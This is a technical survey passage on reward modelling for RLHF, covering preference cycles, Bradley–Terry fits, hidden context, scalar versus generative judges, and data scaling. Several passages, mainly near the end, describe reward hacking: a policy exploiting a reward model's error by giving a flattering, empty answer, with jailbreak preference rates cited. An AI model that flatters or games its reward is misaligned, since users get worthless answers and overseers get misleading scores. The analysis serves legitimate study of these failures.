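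*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that, without ties, a reward function can reproduce every majority preference if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter because its reward differences also determine the size of each majority. If 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, the model adds the log-odds and predicts that 98.8% prefer A to C. If only 70% actually prefer A to C, the model can still rank the responses correctly as A, B, C, but no set of scores fits all three percentages.

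*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) splits comparisons into a linear part, which scores can fit, and a cyclic part, which they cannot. For the log-odds in this example, the linear part puts A ahead of C by 2.03 and the cyclic part reduces that lead by 1.18, so A stays ahead. Preferences become cyclic only when the cyclic part outweighs the linear part.

Liu, Long and colleagues also argue that cycles are almost unavoidable. In their model, each labeller builds a ranking by applying Luce's choice rule repeatedly. With at least three labellers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

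This is weaker evidence against reward models than it looks. If labellers rank in this way, their choices between any two responses follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. A single score per response can therefore represent the preferences of the whole population, and the cycles arise because only a few labellers vote on many responses. Cycles among poor responses also do little harm.

Cycles are hard to count in human preference data. A cycle takes three comparisons among the same three responses, but reward-model datasets typically use each response once, and an annotator who ranks a whole list cannot produce a cycle. Language models that act as judges are easier to test. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, reports that GPT-4o violates transitivity 4.7% of the time, Llama-4 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 15.3%. Random choices would violate it 25% of the time.

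*ELSPR* (2025) attributes such cycles to responses of nearly equal quality and to conflicting criteria, as when one answer is the most rigorous and another the most vivid. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that pooling several consistent orderings can also create cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 language models and found that more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67), while models with a strong bias towards one position were more likely to have them. These figures show that judges differ widely, but they don't measure how often people's preferences form cycles.

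### Two groups and one reward

A scalar reward can fit the labels perfectly and still favour the answer with lower average utility. Suppose 60% of annotators value answer A one unit more than B, 40% value B five units more than A, and everyone picks the answer they prefer. Then 60% of labels favour A, and the fitted reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 in favour of A. But the mean utility of A minus that of B is 0.6 · 1 − 0.4 · 5 = −1.4, so B is better on average. This happens even though the preferences contain no cycle and the fit has no error, because the labels do not record how strongly each person prefers an answer.

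If annotators' errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, their choices do carry some information about how strongly they prefer one response. People in the larger group would choose A with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and those in the smaller group with probability σ(−5) ≈ 0.007. About 44% of labels would then favour A, and B would score 0.24 higher than A, which is the right sign but only a sixth of the true difference.

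Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe such cases as examples of hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but is not part of the reward model's input. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which greatly harms the few who need it.

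"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to preferences that depend on hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating the others. The theorem assumes that pairs are sampled uniformly at random and that the reward function can assign any value to any response. Without regularisation, the gradient is zero at the minimum of the loss, which makes each response's predicted average win rate equal its observed one. The predicted rate rises with the response's score, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by Borda count.

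The Borda count always follows the majority when there are two responses, but can depart from it when there are three. Suppose the 60% rank A > B > C and the 40% rank B > C > A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The fitted reward is now about 0.31 higher for B than for A, even though the same 60% still prefer A to B.

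The learned order of A and B therefore depends on which other responses are in the data. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), a suitable reweighting of the loss can at least make the result robust to clones, or near-copies of a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would rank first.

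Mean utility cannot serve as a substitute, because no deterministic algorithm can always recover even the order of mean utilities from comparisons alone, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove. In the two-answer example, the labels would be the same if the smaller group preferred B by one unit instead of five, but the mean would then favour A by 0.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

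A less flexible reward function can fail to reflect even a unanimous preference. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features and tests them against two standards from social choice theory, the study of voting rules. Pareto optimality requires the reward to rank a above b whenever every person does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to reproduce the majority's ranking whenever the majority's pairwise preferences form a ranking that the features can express. The paper proves that Bradley–Terry fails both standards, as do rules based on a broad class of other convex losses. With unrestricted scores, Bradley–Terry meets the Pareto standard but can still break majority consistency, as it did when C joined the comparison.

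The proof starts with two groups that rank three responses in opposite orders. The best Bradley–Terry fit puts all its weight on the feature that divides the groups and none on a second feature that both may value slightly. If two further responses differ mainly in the second feature, the fitted reward can rank them in the opposite order from the one everyone prefers.

Ge and colleagues construct a different rule that meets both standards. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that produces fewer violations than linear Bradley–Terry, but leaves open how to run it efficiently on many responses. The theorem strictly applies only when the features stay fixed. Developers usually train the features too, which may make violations rarer.

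### When disagreement is mostly noise

Random disagreement can average out in a single score, and defenders of such scores can argue that much disagreement is random. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, Bradley–Terry ranks responses by mean utility if individual deviations from that mean are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Random disagreement about which of two similar summaries flows better fits this description, but disagreement over the Pell Grant does not, because it varies with income and concentrates on one kind of response.

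Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of hidden context in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Annotators chose the more helpful response in half of its comparisons and the less harmful response in the other half. The researchers trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each response, then calculated the share of variation in scores that the text explains.

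| Training data | Normal distribution | Set of fixed score levels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmless only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both kinds of model detected the conflict between the two instructions, although neither received the instruction as an input. However, their estimates of the level differ, and the unexplained share includes random error as well as real disagreement, so the numbers are more useful for comparing datasets than for estimating how divided people are.

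On jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. Training on the harmlessness data alone lowered the rate to 3.7%, but the resulting model judged helpfulness no better than chance.

### Whose opinions the score matches

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compares seven open reward models with people's answers to questions on social and political topics. It scores every answer option with each model, converts each score r into a probability proportional to e^r, and measures how closely these probabilities match the distribution of people's answers, where 1 is a perfect match. On PRISM, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across the models.

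The best-matched groups were largely the same across models. On OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67 across all groups. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.05 for citizenship. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education.

The scale of the scores complicates these results because comparisons do not determine it. A reward model with small gaps between scores gives a nearly even distribution over the options, which is fairly close to the answers of any group whose members are divided. Some of the difference between 0.732 and 0.930 may therefore be due to scale alone. Scale may also explain part of the agreement about groups, since people with extreme views, who ranked low in Elle's results, would match an even distribution badly whichever model produced it.

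### Modelling preferences without a score

A model that takes two responses as input and predicts which one a person would prefer can represent any pattern of choices, including cycles. It requires more computation, because comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 runs of the model, while scoring each response separately takes eight.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that needs less computation, the General Preference Model. It turns each response into a vector and computes the log-odds that one response is preferred to another as vᵀWv′, where v and v′ are their vectors and W is a matrix chosen so that swapping the responses reverses the sign. For two-dimensional vectors of length 1, the log-odds can be the sine of the angle between them. Three such vectors 120° apart then form a cycle in which each response beats the next with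 a probability of 0.70.

No fourth vector in that plane can beat all three, so the model cannot represent a clearly best answer. Extra dimensions help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle in which no response can beat every member. They therefore add an ordinary reward gap, r(y) − r(y′), to the cyclic term. On RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, the combination did better than either part alone, but the gain with the small model Gemma-2B-it was only 1.23%.

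Without scores, policy training needs another objective. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, two policies play against each other, and each tries to produce the response that people would prefer. The solution, leaving aside any KL penalty, is the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

For the three annotators with cyclic majorities, the solution gives each of A, B and C a third of the time, and no opponent beats it more than half the time. A policy that always gave A would lose to C two-thirds of the time. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that the solution is a mixture of responses exactly when no response beats every other by majority.

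In the example with the 60% and 40% groups, a majority prefers A to B and to C, so Nash learning always gives A, while the Bradley–Terry reward favours B. Neither method measures how strongly the 40% hold their preferences. Mixing answers also doesn't match them to people, since each of the three annotators gets their favourite a third of the time and their least favourite equally often.

### Richer rewards

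Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues used to measure hidden context, gives each response a mean score μ and a spread s. The normal version predicts

P(a ≻ b) = Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) ).

The spread represents disagreement that would remain with unlimited data, whereas the spread across an ensemble of reward models reflects limited data. A developer can then train the policy on a low percentile of the distribution, which penalises responses that divide people. On the combined HH-RLHF data, using the first percentile of the version with fixed score levels cut the preference for harmful jailbreak responses to 13.4%, but accuracy on helpfulness fell from the ordinary model's 68.2% to 66.2%. Without the low percentile, the distributional model preferred the harmful response 32.1% of the time, worse than the ordinary model. The spreads are also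 hard to estimate, because many combinations of means and spreads fit a 60% majority on a single pair, so the model has to infer them from patterns across many pairs.

Another option is to learn a separate score for each quality, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *Probing Preference Representations* that a single score can lose some of these qualities. They froze trained reward models and tested whether a simple classifier could recover six qualities from the models' internal vectors. Each quality had two possible labels. For RM-Gemma-2B, the classifier was 71.7% accurate on helpfulness but only 54.5% on harmlessness. For Gemma-2-2B, a general language model of similar size, it was 60.1% accurate on helpfulness and 68.7% on harmlessness.

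Separate scores require annotators to judge each response several times, and someone still has to combine the scores. A weighted sum makes the trade-off visible and adjustable, but it rules out some compromises. If three responses score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two qualities, no choice of weights ranks the balanced response first, although maximising the lower of the two scores would select it.

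Developers can also make the reward depend on both the text and the person. The 60% and the 40% would then each have their own reward function, and the policy could give A to one group and B to the other. Each function would be trained on fewer labels, the system would need to identify which group a user belongs to, and candidates for a text that everyone reads would still need a single ranking. Describing the group in the prompt would avoid training separate functions, but Elle found no evidence that such prompts steer reward models away from their existing biases.

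## The network that computes the reward

In practice, r_θ(x, y) is a language model with a modified output, although the formulas so far apply to any function with adjustable parameters. The modification affects what the reward can depend on and how much computation each score takes.

### From a language model to a number

A language model turns every token into a vector of several thousand numbers, and each layer updates every vector using the vectors of earlier tokens. To predict the next token, the model multiplies the last token's final vector by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. In the standard reward model, which Lambert describes in *Reward Modeling*, a scalar head replaces that matrix. The head is a single row of weights w, and the reward is

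r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

where h(x, y) is the final vector at the last token of the prompt and response. Developers use the last token because information in these models flows only from left to right, so no earlier vector depends on the whole response. With vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the original matrix has over 500 million weights, and the scalar head has 4,096.

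Suppose the vectors had only three entries and w = (−0.5, 1, 1). If the moon-landing answer about white suits had the vector (1, 2, 0.5) and the answer about rocket stages had (2, 0.5, 1), their rewards would be 2.0 and 0.5.

The reward is therefore a linear function of learned features, which are nonlinear functions of the text because the layers combine prompt and response. For example, a feature can respond to short words only when the prompt mentions a child. If developers freeze the backbone (the layers below the head), training can only reweight existing features. If they train the backbone too, each preference pair pushes the preferred response's vector in the direction of w and the rejected one's in the opposite direction, which can create new features or overwrite old ones.

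A reward model with a scalar head computes its score in a fixed number of layers. It cannot generate intermediate results and build on them, which matters if a response contains a long calculation, but it takes little compute to run. One pass through the network processes all the tokens in parallel, using roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 trillion operations to score 1,000 tokens.

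### Choices in the training recipe

Developers start from a pretrained model because a useful score depends on the meaning of the prompt and response, much of which a pretrained model already represents (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026, *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*). The reward model also inherits the starting model's biases. The choice of starting model can affect performance even at equal size. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight scalar reward models on the same 26 million preference pairs. The one built on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, while the one built on Qwen3-8B averaged 79.3.

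Freezing the backbone avoids most of the computation in training. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) put a linear head on an intermediate layer of a frozen model that handles images and text. They trained the head to score a caption from the web above an altered copy. This required no human preference labels, although they used labelled data to choose the layer. They then retrained the head on a policy's own outputs, labelled by an automatic checker. This reduced hallucination in the policy's captions by 5.1 points on CHAIR, a measure of objects that a caption mentions but the image lacks, but the retrained head scored lower on every reward benchmark. With a frozen backbone, what the head measures depends largely on the comparisons used to train it.

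Reward models are usually trained for a single pass over the data to limit overfitting, but rankings can make the network train on the same text several times in that pass. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight of the 36 pairs, so if developers shuffle the pairs into the dataset, the network trains on each response eight times. To avoid this, InstructGPT's developers put all the pairs for a prompt into one batch and averaged their loss, which also stopped long rankings from outweighing short ones. Grouping saves computation too, because the network scores each response once, for nine evaluations instead of the 72 needed to process the pairs separately. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that increasing the batch size from 256 to 10,240 pairs reduced compute by about 35% with the same final performance.

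Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so some developers add a centring penalty to fix their overall level. The penalty is commonly η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², added to the loss for each pair, with a small weight η. With η = 0.01, scores of 12.0 and 10.5 add a penalty of 5.06, while scores of 0.75 and −0.75 have the same gap and add nothing. The penalty keeps scores in a convenient range, but it also pulls the average score of each pair towards zero, even when both answers to one prompt are terrible and both answers to another are excellent.

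In practice, the level of scores on a prompt is not arbitrary, even though the Bradley–Terry loss leaves it free. Hasanaliyev and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from five language models and scored them with reward models trained on that loss. They then predicted a language model's average score on a prompt using a linear function of the prompt's text embedding. For OpenAssistant-RM, the predictions explained between 46% and 59% of the variation across held-out prompts. Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that training on many prompts with few responses each encourages the network to use one scale for all of them. A predictable level may still be wrong, since the reward model might simply give lower scores to all mathematics answers.

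Developers can also keep the token-predicting layer and add an ordinary text-prediction loss, so that training minimises L_score + α · L_text. This can stop the backbone from losing what it learned in pre-training. Cobbe and colleagues combined the two losses in 2021 for a model that judged solutions to school mathematics problems, but according to Lambert the practice did not become the default. Meta used the margin loss for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the team scaled up the data.

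### Reward models that write a verdict

A generative reward model, or judge, keeps the token-predicting layer and gives its judgement as text. In the simplest version, a program inserts the prompt and response into a template that ends with a question, such as "Is this a good answer?", and reads off the probabilities of the tokens "Yes" and "No". The log of their ratio can serve as the reward. If u_Yes and u_No are the matrix rows for the two tokens, then

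log( p(Yes) / p(No) ) = (u_Yes − u_No) · h

because converting logits to probabilities divides both by the same total, which cancels. This reward is also linear in the last vector. If developers train the whole network, a verdict token without reasoning can therefore express essentially the same rewards as a scalar head. The main difference is where training starts. A new scalar head usually has random weights, so its first scores are meaningless, whereas u_Yes − u_No already reflects how the language model uses the two words. This is why developers can prompt a general language model to act as a judge without any further training.

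A pairwise judge receives both responses in one prompt and picks the better one. It can compare details directly and, unlike a score, represent cycles of preference, but its verdict may depend on the order of the responses. Suppose the log-odds favour the white-suits answer by 1.2 when it comes first, but favour the rocket answer by 0.4 when the rocket answer comes first. Averaging the two orders gives the white-suits answer a lead of (1.2 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.4. The bias towards whichever response comes first is (1.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.8. The judging prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models, which Lambert reproduces, includes an instruction to ignore order and length. Averaging over both orders removes the effect of order whether or not the judge follows that instruction, but it doubles the computation.

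Some judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. Each new token gives the network another pass, and later tokens can build on earlier ones. Such a judge can multiply two numbers, or count the sentences in a moon-landing answer, and then use the result. But the verdict then depends on which reasoning the judge samples. If 70% of samples for a pair lead to the right verdict, a majority vote over five samples is right about 84% of the time. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports only modest gains from majority votes over 5 or 16 samples. This suggests that most errors occur on pairs that the judge gets wrong in most samples, so voting cannot correct them.

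Developers can also supply the criteria as text, in a rubric. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a method for training agents that write research reports. The judge receives the question, the report and one criterion at a time, and returns a whole number from 0 to 4, which a program divides by 4. For the moon-landing prompt, the criteria might be accuracy, vocabulary and length. Grades of 3, 4 and 2 become 0.75, 1 and 0.5, and with equal weights the reward is 0.75. Rubrics let developers change the criteria without retraining the judge and see why an answer lost marks. However, a quality that the rubric omits, such as warmth, has no direct effect on the reward.

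### Training a judge

Supervised training raises the probability of the correct verdict token. For a pairwise judge, the loss −log p(correct) has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss, with the judge's log-odds in place of the reward gap.

Preference data rarely include reasoning to imitate, so developers often train reasoning judges by reinforcement learning. According to *RM-OPD* (2026), the prevailing approach for general-purpose judges is to train on a mix of data from many domains, typically using an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The judge writes several judgements of the same pair, and each gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if not. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight verdicts are right, each right one gets 0.58 and each wrong one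 −1.73. If all eight are right, they all get zero and the judge learns nothing from that pair.

Raychev and colleagues compared ways of training a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge to choose between short stories.

| Training method | Agreement with labels |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| Imitating its own successful reasoning | 60.7% |
| Imitating a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning | 64.7% |
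| GRPO | 83.2% |

The labels came from another trained judge, which agreed with Reddit users' votes 79% of the time, so the percentages do not directly measure agreement with people. The researchers also gave correct verdicts a bonus if the judge's majority verdict was right in both orders. The bonus had almost no effect on training because it doubled all the correct rewards in a group and GRPO's normalisation cancelled the doubling.

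*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) criticises training on the verdict alone in the expectation that good reasoning will follow. With only two options, a judge that guesses is right half the time, and when it is right, training reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess. *RM-OPD* objects to mixed-domain training because the domains interfere with one another and one reward per judgement provides too little information. It instead trains a separate specialist judge for each domain and then a single student. The student writes its own judgements, and the specialists supply a target for every token. The student outperformed mixed-domain training on safety, mathematics and code.

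### From verdicts to rewards

A pairwise verdict does not score either response, so developers have to convert verdicts into scores or choose an algorithm that uses pairs directly. Raychev and colleagues used online direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on fresh preference pairs without scores. The policy generated two responses, the judge compared them in both orders, and a program added up the verdicts and discarded pairs whose verdicts cancelled out.

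For algorithms that need a numerical reward for each response, a program can sample several responses to one prompt and reward each with the fraction of its comparisons that it wins. If A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D, the rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. These are equally spaced even if A is far better than the rest and the others are nearly equal. Averaging the judge's probabilities instead of counting wins preserves some information about the gaps. If there are only three responses, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three get 0.5.

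The win share also depends on the other responses in the group, so the average reward stays at 0.5 however much the policy improves. This does no harm in GRPO, which uses only differences within a group, but developers cannot use the average to track progress.

Judging every pair among eight responses in both orders takes 56 calls. Comparing each response with one fixed reference answer takes 16, and a knockout tournament takes 14, although a knockout does not fully rank the losers. *RankBuffer* (2026) is one of several recent proposals to reduce the computation that ranking-based rewards require.

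### The designs compared

| Design | Rewards or choices it can express | What it builds in | Calls to score eight responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head, trained backbone | One score per response, after a fixed number of layers | Pretrained features and transitive preferences | 8, with no text to write |
| Scalar head, frozen backbone | Weighted sums of existing features | The assumption that these features already capture quality | 8, with no text to write |
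| Verdict token, one response | The same as a scalar head with a trained backbone | The pretrained use of words such as "Yes" | 8, with one token each |
| Verdict token, two responses | Any pattern of choices, including cycles | Sensitivity to order, unless a program averages both orders | 56 for all pairs in both orders |
| Reasoning before a verdict | Judgements that take several written steps | The judge's own criteria and habits of reasoning | 8 or 56, often with hundreds of tokens each |
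| Rubric | A combination of stated criteria | The choice and weights of the criteria | 8 for each criterion |

Reasoning takes more computing time than the number of calls suggests, because a judge has to write its tokens one after another. Reasoning for 500 tokens takes 500 successive passes, whereas a scalar head needs one. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) suggests lightweight or cascaded checks for systems that need many scores quickly. In a cascade, a fast model handles most responses and passes the difficult ones to a slower judge.

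The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that generative reward models typically beat scalar ones built on the same language model in some reasoning tasks, especially selecting among several answers. Lambert reports that generative models tend to score lower than scalar ones on reward-model benchmarks. The type of question may explain some of the disagreement. Liu, Zeng and colleagues used JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, to test their 8-billion-parameter Llama-based scalar model against o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, at its highest effort setting. The scalar model was more accurate on knowledge (76.6% against 67.5%), but o3-mini was more accurate on reasoning (89.8% against 75.5%) and coding (100% against 78.6%). Writing out steps should help more when the judge can work out the answer than when it has to recall a fact. However, the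 two models also differ in training data and probably in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

### Size and data

An early estimate of the value of size and data comes from Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fits a formula to reward models trained on comparisons of helpfulness:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000)

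where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. With natural logarithms, doubling the data adds about one percentage point and doubling the parameters adds half a point. The formula did not carry over to summaries, where behaviour changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tested much larger quantities of data. They took about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, labelled the one with more net votes as preferred, and trained scalar reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters in a single pass. The results depended on the kind of test:

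- On adversarial tests, in which the worse answer contains a planted error or misses the point, loss fell steadily with more data at every model size.
- On questions with a known answer, the larger models improved on more of the tests, while the small ones improved little or not at all.
- On subjective preferences, neither size nor data produced a clear trend.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the subjective tests partly reward style, such as longer answers, while their larger models were more neutral about style. Another possible reason is that annotators disagree, which limits how well any single score can predict their choices. The source of the training data also affected performance. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange scored 84.4 on RewardBench, a widely used test set for reward models. The same number of pairs from Reddit gave 77.0, and from Quora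 69.0. Training only on StackExchange's mathematics board gave 83.3, so much of what the model learned from mathematical answers carried over to other subjects.

The resulting models can also be trained further on ordinary preference data. Starting from one of these models improved results by more than 5% on many subtasks, and the gains were larger when the preference dataset was small.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that more data helped only after they had checked the labels. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people verified some labels using search engines and other tools. Language models labelled further pairs, using similar human-verified pairs as examples, and a reward model's mistakes determined which kinds of pairs to label next. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the rest without human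 help.

In tests on an early version of the data, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the initial model, but about 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Annotators improved the average by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 when they also had written guidance and tools.

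With the checked data, larger models also did better. In the developers' own tests, the average score rose from 70.9 for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2 at 1.7 billion, 77.8 at 4 billion and 79.3 at 8 billion. These results do not contradict those of Wang and colleagues. Their raw votes came from a site they had selected for quality, and they also found little benefit from scale on subjective preferences.

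Smaller datasets can also work for generative models. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) lists a baseline judge that was trained on 9,000 examples for supervised learning and 21,000 for reinforcement learning, and averaged 76.9 on five benchmarks. DeepSeek-GRM-16B used 1.2 million and 237,000 examples respectively and averaged 65.2, although the two judges differ in more than their data. Feedback from ordinary users may replace some annotation. *WildReward* (2026) trained models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on real conversations, without annotated preference pairs, and reports that they surpassed reward models with 70 billion parameters.

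### What developers reported in 2026

Technical reports on two Chinese language models from 2026 describe different choices, so neither represents the whole industry. *GLM-5* (2026) describes combining fixed rules, trained outcome reward models and generative reward models for general tasks. "Outcome reward model" has several meanings, and here it means a learned model that scores a complete response. According to the report, rules are precise but cover only what developers can specify exactly. Outcome reward models give efficient, low-variance scores, but a policy can more easily exploit superficial patterns in them. Generative models resist this better, but their scores vary more. The developers also used answers by human experts as examples of style, because training only on model-written text had tended to produce verbose and formulaic answers.

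*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its developers stopped using scalar reward models. Rules and test cases still supply the reward for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, the policy itself acts as a generative reward model and scores responses with the help of rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to judge. The developers say that this makes scoring highly robust and requires only a small, diverse set of human annotations, but their description of the method includes no measurements to support the claim. Using one network for both roles risks shared errors, because a network that has learned a false claim may write it in an answer and then approve it as the judge.

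## What a network can learn from a limited set of comparisons

A developer may have a few hundred thousand comparisons, but the reward model has to score any text that the policy might write. Nearly all its scores are therefore extrapolations. Their accuracy depends on which reward functions the network can represent, which texts the annotators saw, and which function training selects from the many that fit the labels.

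Realisability is the assumption that some setting θ of the network's parameters gives r_θ(x, y) = r⋆(x, y) for every prompt and response, apart from a constant for each prompt. If no setting does, the model is misspecified. Suppose a reward model uses a weighted sum of two features, whether the prompt mentions a child and whether the answer uses short words. The prompt feature cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the model must give short words the same value for every reader. If 70% of the prompts mention a child, and annotators always choose short words for children and technical ones for everybody else, the fitted advantage of short words is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 for both groups. More labels would not change this, but a network could fit both groups if it let the value of short words depend on whether the prompt mentions a child.

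Misspecification is one of three reasons why a fitted reward can miss the truth. Let R(r) be the average Bradley–Terry loss of a reward function r on an unlimited supply of comparisons from the same source as the training data. Let r_F be the best function that the network can represent, r_n the function it can represent that best fits the n collected comparisons, and r̂ the function that training returns. Then

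R(r̂) − R(r⋆) = [ R(r_F) − R(r⋆) ] + [ R(r_n) − R(r_F) ] + [ R(r̂) − R(r_n) ].

These brackets are the approximation error (the network cannot represent the reward), the estimation error (the data do not determine it) and the optimisation error (training does not find the best fit). A more flexible network reduces the approximation error, and more comparisons reduce the estimation error. The optimisation error can be negative, because a network trained for only one pass fits the training labels less closely but may predict new ones better. All three errors are averages over comparisons like those in the training data, so a total close to zero does not guarantee accurate scores on text that a later policy writes.

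### Coverage and inductive bias

Chaudhari and colleagues isolate the estimation problem by making generous assumptions about everything else. They suppose that feedback reveals r⋆ exactly for each labelled response, and that the network fits all these values perfectly. Many functions still fit, and almost all of them are wrong elsewhere. Two coverage ratios express how little of the space has labels:

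κ = labelled prompts / possible prompts

ρ = labelled responses / possible responses to the labelled prompts

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different prompts of 20 tokens. InstructGPT's reward model dataset has 33,000 prompts, so κ, the fraction of possible prompts in the dataset, is about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁶. The same vocabulary allows roughly 10²²⁵ different responses of 50 tokens. If annotators rank nine of them for a prompt, ρ, the fraction of possible responses they rank, is below 10⁻²²⁴.

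These ratios count every string equally, although most strings are gibberish that no policy is likely to write. A tiny ratio also doesn't by itself rule out good predictions. A straight line fitted to twenty measurements may predict well if the relationship really is straight, even though the measurements cover a vanishing share of the points on the line. But with ratios this small, labels alone cannot determine the reward. The rest comes from inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training procedure to favour some of the functions that fit the data over others.

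Inductive bias can favour the wrong function even when the right one fits the training data equally well. Suppose the true reward depends only on accuracy, but in every training pair the preferred answer is one unit more accurate and two units longer. A model that scores answers by w₁ · accuracy + w₂ · length fits the labels equally well for any weights with the same value of w₁ + 2w₂, including the correct choice w₂ = 0. Gradient descent from zero moves the weights in the direction (1, 2) at every step, so length ends up with twice the weight of accuracy and accounts for four-fifths of the score gap in each training pair. The model then gives a lower score to an answer that is one unit more accurate but one unit shorter.

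Useful coverage therefore depends on the kinds of difference the comparisons contain as well as on their number, because a million more pairs like these would leave the two weights just as hard to separate.

### Small average errors and large losses

Low error on the training distribution does not ensure a good policy. For a given prompt, let ŷ be the response with the highest learned reward and y⋆ the one with the highest true reward. A policy that trusts the reward model gives ŷ. Its regret, the true reward it loses by doing so, satisfies

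r⋆(y⋆) − r⋆(ŷ) ≤ [ r⋆(y⋆) − r(y⋆) ] + [ r(ŷ) − r⋆(ŷ) ]

because r(ŷ) is at least r(y⋆). The reward model can thus cause regret by underrating the best response or by overrating its own favourite. If the average absolute error on the training distribution is ε, and a response has probability p in that distribution, the error on that response can be as large as ε/p. Low average error therefore guarantees low regret only if ε is small compared with the probability of the rarest response that optimisation might select.

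Suppose 99.9% of the training distribution consists of ordinary answers about the moon landing, with true rewards between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them all correctly. The other 0.1% is an answer that flatters the reader and contains no information. Its true reward is 0, but the reward model scores it 2. The average error is only 0.002, but the flattering answer has the highest score, and a policy that always gives it loses the entire reward of the best ordinary answer.

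A KL penalty does not necessarily stop the policy from always giving the flattering answer. If the reference model gives that answer with probability 0.001, the penalty for always giving it is β · log 1000, or about 0.69 when β = 0.1. Subtracting this from the answer's reward of 2 leaves 1.31, while a policy that gives only ordinary answers cannot score above 1.

Liu, Shi and Sun describe the general problem as distribution shift. Developers fit the reward model to one distribution of prompts and responses, but optimisation then changes that distribution and may favour responses that were rare or absent in the preference data. High accuracy on held-out pairs from the original distribution does not rule this out.

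### Guarantees for linear rewards

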